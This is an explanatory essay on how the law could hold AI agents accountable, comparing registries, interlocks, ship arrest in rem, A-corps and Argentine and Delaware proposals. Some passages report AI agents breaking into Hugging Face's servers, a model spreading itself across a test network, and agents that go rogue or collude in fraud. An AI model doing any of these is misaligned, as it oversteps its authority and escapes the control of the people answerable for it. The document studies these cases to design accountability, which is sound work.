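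Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to courts and regulators. The florist would gain little from this except a number that growers could recognise.

Standard registration records the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. In exchange, the deployer gets legal protections, including limited liability, which restricts how much a claimant can recover. A court could set the protection aside when somebody has abused it, which company law calls "piercing the veil".

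For full registration, the deployer must also post a surety bond, which pays claimants if the deployer does not. A smart contract, a program that releases money when set conditions are met, would hold the bond. The deployer also accepts a dispute procedure in a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. The benefits at this tier seem mainly commercial. A grower can see that money backs the order, and an insurer has better information for setting a premium. Werbach expects the resulting insurance market to sustain the system without a government mandate.

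One weakness is that the protections begin at the standard tier, but only the full tier requires a bond. If the law capped the florist's liability at €10,000 and its agent caused a €60,000 loss, the grower would be €50,000 worse off than under the tool view, unless a court lifted the cap. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the bond before granting any protection.

Limited liability also fits awkwardly with an agent that is not a person. Shareholders have limited liability because the company's debts belong to the company and not to them. A registered agent owes nothing, so the protection would have to be a cap on the deployer's own debts or a fund set aside for claims. Setting up a fund comes close to giving the agent a legal entity of its own.

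### Hadfield's duty to check

Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a company register is mainly useful because it lets claimants find out where to send court papers. A business has to give an address and name someone who will accept the papers, so claimants don't have to track down its shareholders. She wants AI agents to have public, durable and traceable identification for the same purpose. The grower would look up the agent's number and find the person or business that the law holds answerable.

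Hadfield also proposes that the law require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks must check that a business opening an account is registered. With a similar duty for agents, the state would not have to find every unregistered agent itself, because anyone dealing with one would have a legal reason to turn it away.

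Registration would also give regulators what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If a regulator revoked an agent's registration, the agent's trading partners would have to stop dealing with it. Revocation would not shut down the software, however, so the agent could still send threatening emails.

In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a separate register for the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested each model and what risks they knew of. This would help officials understand the technology, but it would not help the grower, since thousands of unrelated businesses may run agents on the same model.

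Hadfield does not rule out personhood, and sees a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued themselves, which would also require registration. This may lead opponents of personhood to suspect that a register is the first step towards it, although motor vehicles have been registered for more than a century without acquiring rights.

### The August 2026 workshop

On 8 and 9 August 2026, Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, hosted 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design. An agent would register with a third-party registry and link itself to a principal, the legal person responsible for it. It would receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which lets the registry trace the principal but does not itself reveal the principal's name.

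Hadfield and colleagues compare this identifier to a licence plate. Every witness to a car accident sees the same plate, but in existing identity systems "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same user. If the workshop's version works that way, two growers cheated by the same agent could not discover this by comparing identifiers and would have to ask the registry.

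The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, which should normally list the models it runs on, the tests they have undergone, the principal's identity, and what the agent has authority to do. The grower could ignore all this when an order is €20, check that the agent has an identifier when it is €9,000, and ask for proof of authority before signing a year's contract.

The design needs no new statute or government body, because companies could build it from existing and proposed protocols. It is therefore the easiest of the schemes to start, but probably also the easiest to avoid, since nobody has to register or check. Hadfield and colleagues, however, suggest stricter identity requirements for riskier activities, such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

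### Checking authority before the agent acts

*Law at the Speed of AI* sets out a design called "Autonomy Under Law", which would connect the register to the agent's daily operation. Each agent would get an entry tied to an identified legal person, preferably when that person creates the agent. One document attached to the entry, like a birth certificate, records who created and owns the agent. Another, the mandate, states what the agent may do, when it must ask a human and how its work can end.

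A separate program called a legal interlock checks each of the agent's legally significant acts against the mandate. It can allow the act, refuse it, refer it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that holds the full records. If the florist had required approval for orders above €10,000 and the agent tried to spend €12,000, the interlock would stop the order and ask the florist.

The grower's software would check the agent's credential against the public record without contacting the florist. If the agent created a helper to compare prices, the helper would get a child entry and could never have wider authority than the agent. Revoking the agent's authority would also end the helper's. Even a helper that existed for thirty seconds would leave a record of what it did and for whom.

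Werbach's bond and dispute procedure deal with harm after it happens, while the interlock is meant to prevent some of it. Fixed rules work as badly for questions of judgement here as they do in the spending controls that Desai and Riedl recommend. The design therefore leaves standards such as reasonableness in ordinary language and lets the parties name a human or an AI model to decide whether they have been met.

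The evidence for the design is thin so far. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites tests of a simpler layer of rules placed around four advanced chatbots. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, but the tests covered single answers to government queries, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations. The protocol an agent would use to present its authority to strangers has no detailed technical specification yet.

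The table compares the four schemes from the grower's side.

| Scheme | What goes on the register | Who must register | How the grower checks | An agent with no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers | The agent, as a legal object with a named deployer | Nobody, but the protections are an incentive | Consults the entry | Can still trade, without the protections |
| Public register with a duty to check | The agent, linked to an answerable party | Every agent, under a statute | Has to confirm that the registration is valid | Others may not lawfully deal with it |
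| August workshop | The agent, through a third-party registry | Nobody at first | Chooses how much to ask the registry | Each counterparty decides |
| Autonomy Under Law | Each agent, with child entries for helpers and copies | Whoever is legally answerable for the agent | Software compares a credential with the record | Participants refuse it |

All four register the agent itself, rather than the model it runs on or the user's account. Autonomy Under Law is the most explicit about copies, giving each running copy its own entry.

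### What the law requires so far

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Articles 49 and 71, a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market or into service. Providers must also register systems in the listed fields that they have decided are not high-risk. The entry identifies the product and its provider, so a rejected applicant could not use it to trace a particular agent to the employer using it. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that most agents probably fall outside the listed uses.

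Hadfield notes that China has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, but the United States has none specifically for AI. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would create one and would also put fiduciary-style duties on consumer agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine described the bill that summer as pending before the Senate commerce committee.

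The bill would register the companies that provide agents rather than each agent. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the interfaces that large platforms would have to open to them. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules. A federal standards agency would choose or write technical standards that let platforms verify an agent's identity and registration. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, each agent would also need documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope from its user, and would have to keep records of its actions.

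The bill has two gaps that would limit how much it helps somebody like the grower. It does not cover agents that operate a user's own browser and appear to the platform to be the user, so an unregistered agent might still get in that way. It also does not determine who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority.

Other governments are at an earlier stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* found no digital identity system in force that covers AI agents, although a draft law presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would let software have an electronic identity linked to its owner or manager. In Singapore, the member of parliament Tin Pei Ling argued on 4 November that agents need to be identifiable and accountable (CNA, *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents*, 2026). Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied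 that the government was working on safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). One option, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026), is to track AI through the domain name system, the internet's address book.

Several companies want to list AI agents in the same internet address book, but no common standard for agent identity appears to have won adoption in 2026. In July, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on finding agents online. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* reports that by September the IETF had several competing drafts but no working group. One draft, DNSid, would give an agent a lasting identity that is backed by a responsible party and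 can still be traced after the agent's domain name changes hands. Agents already use other protocols to communicate and to prove that they have permission to enter a system, but these protocols do not establish who is legally responsible for the agents.

### What counts as one agent

AI agents are harder to count than ships because they can be copied. The florist could run forty copies of its buying agent in the week before Valentine's Day, and a registrar would have to decide whether they are one agent or forty. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can also split, merge and work in swarms, and that what looks like a single agent is often several running programs based on different models.

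Whether the florist's forty copies can share one number depends on what the register is for. If one copy cheats the grower, a shared number is enough for a claim, because the florist answers for all forty. An investigator who wants to know why that copy cheated, and whether the others will do the same, needs to tell them apart. Child entries would allow this. The workshop participants also wanted identifiers that record which agent came from which, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

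That reply works when a known deployer makes the copies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that tying an agent to an owner is still not enough, because copies can come to behave differently. It proposes a new kind of legal entity.

Copying could also weaken penalties. Pearson lists a persistent identity among the conditions under which money can discipline an agent. If a regulator revokes one copy's registration and the florist can start an identical copy under a new number, the florist loses almost nothing. The register would have to keep the record against the florist as well as the agent, much as a tanker's history stays with its IMO number when the owner renames it.

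### Operators who will not register

Fraudsters have no reason to register agents that could then be traced back to them. Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen concede that the rules would mostly cover agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

The usual reply, as with agents that have no owner, is to put the duty on hosts. In a response to Cowen and Pearson, Broughel compares this with the rules that make banks identify their customers. Criminals evade those rules with false papers and shell companies, but nobody concludes that banks should stop checking who their customers are. He thinks the fair test is whether the rules improve behaviour at the margin.

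Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", and any provider that follows the rules could refuse it. This is harsher than the law of the sea, under which a stateless ship can be boarded but its activities are not illegal just because it is stateless.

An honest deployer whose agent a platform refuses by mistake would need some remedy, just as the law of the sea provides compensation for a mistaken boarding. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks from 2013 to drop lawful but unpopular customers such as payday lenders and gun dealers. He objects to the choice of targets and the use of quiet pressure instead of a statute, but still defends acting through intermediaries. The AI AGENT Act would go some way towards a remedy by requiring platforms to report refusals to the FTC for possible review.

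Refusing service to unregistered agents works only on agents that are trying to buy or sell something. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its servers, so they had no need to present credentials. Self-copying agents raise the same difficulty. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts an experiment by Anthropic in which researchers made the break-in step trivially easy, and an openly available model then spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. Participating businesses would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy like that, but their refusal would not remove it from the machines it had taken over.

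Registration therefore works better for dealing with abandoned and careless agents than with hostile ones. It could still help investigators indirectly. If most legitimate agents carried a valid registration number, an agent without one would stand out, whereas today a payment company can learn nothing from a missing number.

### Lax registries

If deployers can choose where to register, a registry can attract business by asking few questions, as some open ship registries do. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out the commercial interests of the domain companies behind several of the identity proposals. Identity Digital, which drafted DNSid, already runs more than 34 million domain names. A company that is paid for each entry has a reason to make registration easy.

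Some proponents want a registry that no single company controls. Dyson writes in *A critical and timely question* that Balazs Nemethi's Agent Community Foundation is applying to run a ".agent" domain with strict compliance rules, modeled on the ".edu" domain for education. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends a registry that is independent of every deployer and AI operator and has duties to a court or regulator. The state could run it or accredit someone else to do so. This design also has a commercial side, because a private company, Nooriam, developed and currently maintains its protocols.

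Hadfield objects that private registries can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, which leaves out a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot. A public register solves that problem within a country, but a deployer could still register in a more permissive country.

The Saiga judgment stops countries from rejecting a ship's registration on the ground that its link with the flag state is weak, but no equivalent rule makes them accept foreign registrations of AI agents. A country could therefore choose to recognise only registers that verify who deployers are and answer requests promptly. But if every country drew up its own list of recognised registers, a small business might have to register the same agent many times.

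### Privacy

A register that named everyone behind an agent could let competitors follow the florist's purchases, and it might expose a person who used an agent to look for a divorce lawyer or an HIV test. The workshop's pseudonyms and the Autonomy Under Law register are both meant to prevent this. The public can search that register by agent but not by name, and the registrar keeps the identity of the responsible person.

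Secrecy makes claims harder to bring. In the workshop's design, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it through legal process after an agent had caused harm. A grower owed €9,000 might use that process, but a customer who had lost €60 probably would not. Hadfield's public register is better for small claims because the answerable party is already on public record.

A legislature could treat businesses and private individuals differently. The florist already trades under a public name and would lose little privacy by appearing on a register, so its agents could carry an openly traceable number. An agent running one person's errands could have a pseudonym, with a cheap procedure for identifying that person after a credible complaint. The registrar would need to know which kind of user each agent had, but a sole trader whose agent buys both stock and birthday presents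 would fall into both groups.

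## The case for giving AI agents a legal entity of their own

A register can lead the tulip grower to the florist, but even with a valid number, the grower may not be paid if the florist is bankrupt or nobody can find the agent's deployer. Some scholars and officials would therefore give an agent a legal entity that has its own money and that people could sue by name. The entity would be the accountable unit and would pay claims as far as its assets allowed. The nearest maritime precedent is the action in rem, a claim against a thing, which lets people sue a ship whose owner they cannot reach.

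### Suing a ship

Suppose a cargo ship called the Alder hits an empty ferry in an English port. The ferry company doesn't know who owns the Alder, and may find only a company with a postal address abroad. It can still file a claim that names the ship and describes the defendants as the owners of the Alder. English law allows this for a fixed list of maritime claims, including collision damage, salvage, unpaid crew wages and damaged cargo.

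At the ferry company's request, the court issues a warrant and its officer, the Admiralty Marshal, arrests the ship, traditionally by fixing the warrant to it. The Alder may not then leave port. If it has already sailed, the ferry company can wait for it to come back, because collision damage creates a maritime lien. This is a right over the ship that begins with the collision and survives a sale, even to a buyer who didn't know about the lien.

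Owners usually respond quickly, since a ship under arrest earns nothing and still runs up port fees and wages. They offer security, typically a guarantee from the ship's liability insurer. The Alder can then sail, and the claim continues against the guarantee.

If nobody comes forward, the court can have the ship valued and sold. The buyer gets it free of the old claims, which attach to the sale money instead. The court pays the costs of the arrest and sale first, then usually the holders of maritime liens, then any bank with a mortgage, and then other claimants such as unpaid fuel suppliers. The exact order varies by country.

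### A claim worth more than the ship

Shipowners can usually cap what they pay, even when their ship was at fault. Britain and many other countries apply a 1976 convention, since amended, that bases the cap on the ship's gross tonnage. Caps are set in SDRs, an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar. For property damage, the cap is 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 tons, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000.

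The Alder measures 10,000 tons, so its cap is 1,510,000 + (8,000 × 604) = 6,342,000 SDR. Suppose the damage to the ferry is 9 million SDR and the Alder would sell for 5 million. The crew are owed 300,000 in wages, and a bank has lent 3 million against the ship. In the table, the court pays wages before the collision claim, as many courts do.

| In SDR | The owner appears and relies on the cap | Nobody appears and the court sells the ship |
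|---|---|---|
| Money available | 6,342,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Costs of arrest and sale | Paid separately | 200,000 |
| Crew wages | Paid separately | 300,000 |
| Ferry company receives | 6,342,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Ferry company's remaining loss | 2,658,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Bank receives | Keeps its mortgage | 0 |

The cap applies unless the ferry company proves that the owner personally meant to cause the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably follow. After a sale, the ferry company may still sue the owner personally for more, but it can collect only if the owner has money.

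The bank loses everything in the second case, although it had nothing to do with the collision. That gives banks a reason to insist that the ships they lend against are well run and well insured.

Sovereign immunity prevents a claimant from using any of this against a warship or another government ship on non-commercial service. In 2012 a creditor of Argentina persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the ARA Libertad, a naval training ship, over unpaid government bonds. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ghana to release it.

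### Is the ship the wrongdoer?

American judges once explained these actions by treating the ship as the offender. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the Malek Adhel, an armed brig whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' approval. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the vessel that committed the aggression could be forfeited regardless of its owners' character or conduct.

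That was a government forfeiture, but in The China (1868) the court applied similar reasoning to a private claim. New York law required the steamship China to take a local pilot, whose poor navigation sank a brig off the port. The court held the ship liable even though the owners had not freely chosen the pilot and so were hard to blame for what he did.

English judges, by contrast, have moved away from treating a ship as a legal person. In The Indian Grace (No. 2), the Indian government had won a small claim in India over part of a cargo of munitions after a fire on the ship, then brought an action in rem in London over the rest. A statute barred a second action between the same parties, but India argued that the defendant in London was the ship, not the shipping company it had already sued. The House of Lords rejected that argument in 1997. Lord Steyn treated the ship's personality as a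 fiction that had once been useful, and held that the owners are parties to an action in rem once the court has jurisdiction.

The two theories give different results when no person is at fault. The American theory lets a claimant recover from the ship even if its owner did nothing wrong, whereas the English theory treats arrest mainly as a way to reach an owner who is liable. Holding an AI agent liable for harm that nobody could have prevented would require a rule closer to the one in The China. But even in that case the ship owned nothing, and the money came from the shipowners' property.

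### The ship as an early company

Anderson (2023) argues in *The Sea Corporation* that the fiction was economically important. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most businesses were partnerships, and few could become corporations. Merchants who shared a ship nevertheless had most of what a company's shareholders have today, including limited liability, shares they could sell and a single manager. Anderson calls these arrangements "sea corporations".

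The maritime lien provided what economists call entity shielding, which keeps a business's assets for the business's own creditors. Partners could not create this by contract. Suppose one of the Alder's co-owners gambled away his fortune in 1840. His private creditors might take his share, but a sailmaker or an injured third party with a lien on the ship could be paid out of the ship's value before them. People could therefore deal with the ship without investigating all its owners.

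Anderson also thinks maritime law treats victims better than company law does. Limited liability is most unfair to people who never chose to deal with the business. A supplier can ask for payment in advance, but the ferry company could not bargain with the Alder before the collision. Maritime law ranks such claimants ahead of contract creditors, whereas in an ordinary company's bankruptcy they usually share what is left after secured lenders are paid.

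He finds no evidence that the business corporation descended from the ship. In his account, the two developed separately because merchants on land and at sea had similar problems. This history can support both sides of the argument about AI. It suggests that the law can attach a business and its debts to a thing without a general law of corporations. But companies are now cheap and easy to form, so somebody who wants a separate fund behind an AI agent may not need a new legal form modelled on the ship. The ranking of claims seems more worth borrowing. A legislature that let an agent's entity take loans could still put the people it injures ahead of its lenders.

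### An agent that outlives its owner

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, draws directly on ship arrest. It describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs. The system keeps running for years after its owner dies and then causes harm, and the usual search for a responsible person finds nobody.

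Proponents of giving AI agents a legal entity think maritime courts faced a similar problem long ago, since shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. By treating the ship as the defendant, courts ensured there was always something to sanction. A court could similarly enforce a judgment against an ownerless agent by seizing its operating funds or "arresting" its core software.

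Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, much as one person may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. An agent might be open to sanctions without having a vote. They do not claim that the agent has a mind or deserves rights. It does need an address, meaning a stable name under which people can identify it, contact it and enforce its obligations. A public registry or a cryptographic identity could provide one. Their argument concerns persistent agents that keep memories and act over long periods, not the underlying models.

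Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the same maritime practice differently. They hold that a suit in rem gives the thing no legal standing, though American case names can suggest otherwise. Nobody took *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) to mean that the casks had duties. Such a suit lets a court decide who may keep an object when the owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the object, whether or not they took part.

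They do not oppose AI personhood in general. They argue that treating some advanced future systems as objects could make the law incoherent, for instance if people wanted to leave those systems an inheritance. But they want lawyers to distinguish human beings, whose personhood the law recognises, from companies, whose personhood it creates, and they place ships in neither group.

The Indian Grace supports Alexander and colleagues, and The China gives some support to Leibo and colleagues. The practical difference between the two positions is smaller than it looks, because a legislature could grant the power that Leibo and colleagues want without making an agent a legal person. It could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money in an action in rem and use it to pay the agent's victims. American prosecutors already bring actions in rem against money. In 2020 they sued about 69,370 bitcoin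 linked to Silk Road, an online drug market.

Legal personhood would be useful if the agent had to keep trading after the judgment, because it could own replacement funds, sign a settlement and take out insurance in its own name. But a court dealing with an ownerless agent might reasonably prefer to have its victims paid and shut it down.

### Something to arrest

A ship is unusually easy to sue because it must eventually enter a port, where the local court has power over it. An AI agent may have no comparable location. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that a single conversation with an AI can move between data centres, and even continents, mid-sentence.

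A court would have to act through companies within its jurisdiction. It could order a cloud provider to stop running the agent, or a bank to freeze an account. Money that the agent controls with a private key is harder to seize, since nobody can move it without the key. In the Silk Road case, the government gained control of the bitcoin because the hacker who held it agreed to give it up. An agent might not agree, although a host with full access to its machine could perhaps recover the key.

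The software itself would rarely be worth selling. A shipowner can't replace an arrested ship overnight, but an agent's operator may have another copy running within a minute. Whoever bought the arrested copy at auction would get a program that its old operator still had, and that might run on a model anybody can download for free.

Arresting a ship both stops it and secures the claim. With an AI agent, a court would have to shut down the software, which may prevent more harm, and separately seize money, which may compensate a victim. If the agent has no owner, there is also nobody who would quickly offer the court a guarantee to get it released.

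Some agents would be better targets. One that runs a web shop may have a bank balance, goods in a warehouse and a domain name that loyal customers use. If it has built up years of records in a single place, even its software could be hard to replace. The comparison with ships therefore works best for agents that already look like businesses, and worst for an agent that somebody recently started with a stolen credit card.

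### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the difficulty of knowing which agent to sue. In its example, set in 2030, a householder lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

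The paper separates two kinds of identity an investigator might need. "Thin" identity links an action to a human being who can be investigated or sued, and registration is meant to provide that link. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another by its goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

Many lawyers would adopt only thin identity and hold the human liable. The paper argues that this may not be enough, since agents make many decisions that no human sees and sometimes pursue goals that their users don't share. The Columbia post compares such an agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law doesn't necessarily hold the shareholders liable, but it can hold the employee liable because he knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Similarly, the threat of losing resources could deter an agent that needs them to pursue its goals, whether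 or not it is conscious.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like other companies, it would be a legal person. The government would give each A-corp a secure digital key, and an action would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried a certificate based on that key. An AI manager would hold the key at first and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to order stock up to a certain value.

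This means no one has to decide whether the florist's forty copies are one agent or forty. If all forty acted under the same A-corp's certificate, the grower would sue that A-corp. The proposal requires A-corps to disclose their human owners, so the public record would also show who owned this one. The owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

According to the paper, thick identity should develop by itself. A manager may lose the A-corp's money if it shares its key with an agent whose goals conflict with its own, so it has a reason to delegate carefully. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close, and those that survive should act like single agents with stable goals.

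This prediction is plausible for agents that plan far ahead, but nobody has tested it on a working A-corp. An agent with a single short task may not take the company's later survival into account. The selection process also favours A-corps whose agents agree, and they could agree to commit a profitable fraud. A-corp failures would be expensive for outsiders too, because a bankrupt A-corp cannot compensate the people whose losses helped to bankrupt it.

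The paper predicts that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and the Columbia post proposes mandatory registration in areas such as finance and healthcare. As with the registers, an operator who wanted to avoid the law could still run an agent outside any A-corp.

### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused.

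The A-corp's supporters like the bill's aim but consider its text inadequate. The bill requires neither keys nor disclosure of the company's ultimate owners, so a victim may be unable to connect an agent's act with any particular company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the idea itself, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. CLS Blue Sky Blog replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registered companies with assets a court can seize are easier to control than anonymous software.

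That reply addresses a worry about anonymous agents better than it addresses Harari's. A registered company can lawfully accumulate property and influence. Registration would make it easier to monitor an AI that did so, but it would not make the outcome any more welcome. Limits on what such a company may own or fund would address his concern more directly.

The governing party revived the stalled bill in a Senate committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, specialists gave the committee conflicting views on it, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

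### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so a new kind of company there could spread quickly. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, argued publicly for one in July. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that a ban on AI-run business would fail and that the activity would move offshore. It favors giving an autonomous system a legal form that makes it visible and gives claimants an entity to sue for damages.

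Norm Ai and Delaware both have an interest in the plan. According to its home page, *Agentic Law*, Norm Ai builds AI agents for legal and compliance work and helps to govern agents in regulated businesses. It also leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry. Businesses run by AI under close supervision would presumably be good customers. Delaware would collect fees for forming the new companies, and Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, reports that company taxes and fees already provide about a third of the state's revenue. However, the idea is older than the July article. Delaware News, the state's news service, describes an earlier resolution that directed the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026.

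The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The company would have exactly one member, a person or a Delaware business, that would own it and have to keep it "adequately capitalized". The company could sue and be sued, and could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

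At first AICs could operate only in a 30-month sandbox, a trial under official supervision. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would have to approve each applicant. A test could last up to 24 months. The AIC could trade only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. Before dealing with an organisation, the AIC would have to disclose that it was temporary and that the state did not endorse it, and say where to complain.

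The draft supplies much of what Rajagopalan found missing from a bare grant of legal personhood: a representative, assets and a way to stop the agent. The member names a human to act for it. A registered agent, here a local office that accepts court papers, must have someone present during working hours. Officials can order the company dissolved, and applicants must swear that they can terminate the AI agent. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

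The proposal also deals with the problem that software has no intentions in the human sense. The law would presume that the AI agent intended whatever it did and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. It would also presume that the company knew anything the agent had stored or could work out. Someone the agent deceived would therefore not have to prove what went on inside the model, although the company could try to rebut the presumption.

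### Who pays when an AIC cannot?

The member's protection from liability is the most disputed part of the plan. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection was the incentive to take part. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

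Under the draft, the member does not owe the company's debts merely because it is the member. If the company was adequately capitalised at the time, a claimant also cannot argue that the company was only the member's instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

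The capital test requires the AIC to be able to pay its debts as they fall due and to have assets greater than all its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. The AIC must also hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it. The member must pay in more whenever necessary to keep the company compliant, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the AIC has assets of $150,000, and its agent causes a $2 million loss to a trading partner. The company then needs more than $2.1 million in assets to pass the test. Read literally, the draft requires the member to contribute at least $1.95 million and lets the trading partner enforce that duty. But the draft also says that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters presumably did not intend one large claim to end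 the member's protection, but the text allows that reading. If a court instead gave priority to the limit on liability, the trading partner might recover little more than $150,000. Delaware's legislators would have to decide which rule prevails, and that decision matters more than the choice to call the AIC a separate entity.

Delaware may not settle the question soon. James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor on 26 October asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. A legislator on the subcommittee behind it had already said that it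 would not be introduced before 2027.

Quinn also points out that the records participants submit to regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The sandbox committee would publish a final report, but outsiders could not check it against the original incident reports. That is a poor arrangement for an experiment meant to teach legislators what goes wrong.

### Companies with too little money

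A ship large enough to wreck a ferry is usually worth something, but an AI agent's capacity to do harm does not depend on how much money it has. A program with $500 in its account can delete a hospital's records as thoroughly as one with $5 million.

Limited funds also weaken deterrence, on which the A-corp depends. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 and its manager considers a plan that would earn $2,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, far more than the gain, so the plan is bad for society. But the A-corp cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $50,000, or $500. A manager that cared only about the A-corp's money would go ahead.

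Human owners also limit their liability by splitting a business among many companies. In Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), a taxi had run over a pedestrian in New York. The company that owned it had two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law, $10,000 for each. The pedestrian alleged that one man controlled ten such companies. New York's highest court held that splitting up a fleet in this way was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. Zucca warns about the same practice with businesses spread over many AI entities, each of which would cost much less than a taxi.

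Many shipowners also put each ship in a company of its own, because English law lets a claimant arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner. To counter this, South Africa allows the arrest of an "associated ship" under common control, even if a different company owns it. A law on AI entities could likewise let victims pursue sister entities with the same ultimate owner. Owners would then have little reason to create fifty companies for one business, though the rule would not help victims if none of the owner's entities had any assets.

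### Compulsory insurance

In 1967, maritime claimants faced a defendant worth too little to cover the damage. The tanker Torrey Canyon had run aground off Cornwall and spilled its cargo of crude oil, and arresting the wreck would have been useless. American law still ties the limit on an owner's liability to the ship's value after the accident, which the owners argued was $50, the value of one surviving lifeboat. Britain arrested a sister ship, the Lake Palourde, when it called at Singapore, and Britain and France eventually shared £3 million.

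Governments did not want future claims to depend on a sister ship. A 1969 convention made tanker owners liable for oil pollution, up to a cap and in most cases without proof of fault. It required any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to have insurance or other security, and it let victims claim directly from the insurer. Each tanker carries a certificate of cover that port officials can check.

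A legislature could require the same for AI entities, with the amount based on what the agent can do. An agent that controls payments might need far more cover than one that answers letters. In the example of the A-corp with $50,000, an insurer liable for the full $5 million would charge a premium of about $50,000 for the risky plan if it knew about it. The insurer probably would not see each decision, but it could refuse to cover an agent that had no spending limits or had failed its tests. Delaware's capital test counts cash and other assets and does not mention insurance, though a large policy would usually protect victims better than a modest bank balance.

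Insurers would find some of this difficult because they have centuries of records about ships and hardly any about autonomous agents. They could also face many more losses at once. A storm may sink three ships, but a flaw in a popular model could affect every agent that runs on it in the same afternoon. Insurers would therefore need wide exclusions, large reserves or government support. The minimum cover also has to be high enough to meet realistic claims. The taxi in New York was insured, but the pedestrian still faced a limit of $10,000.

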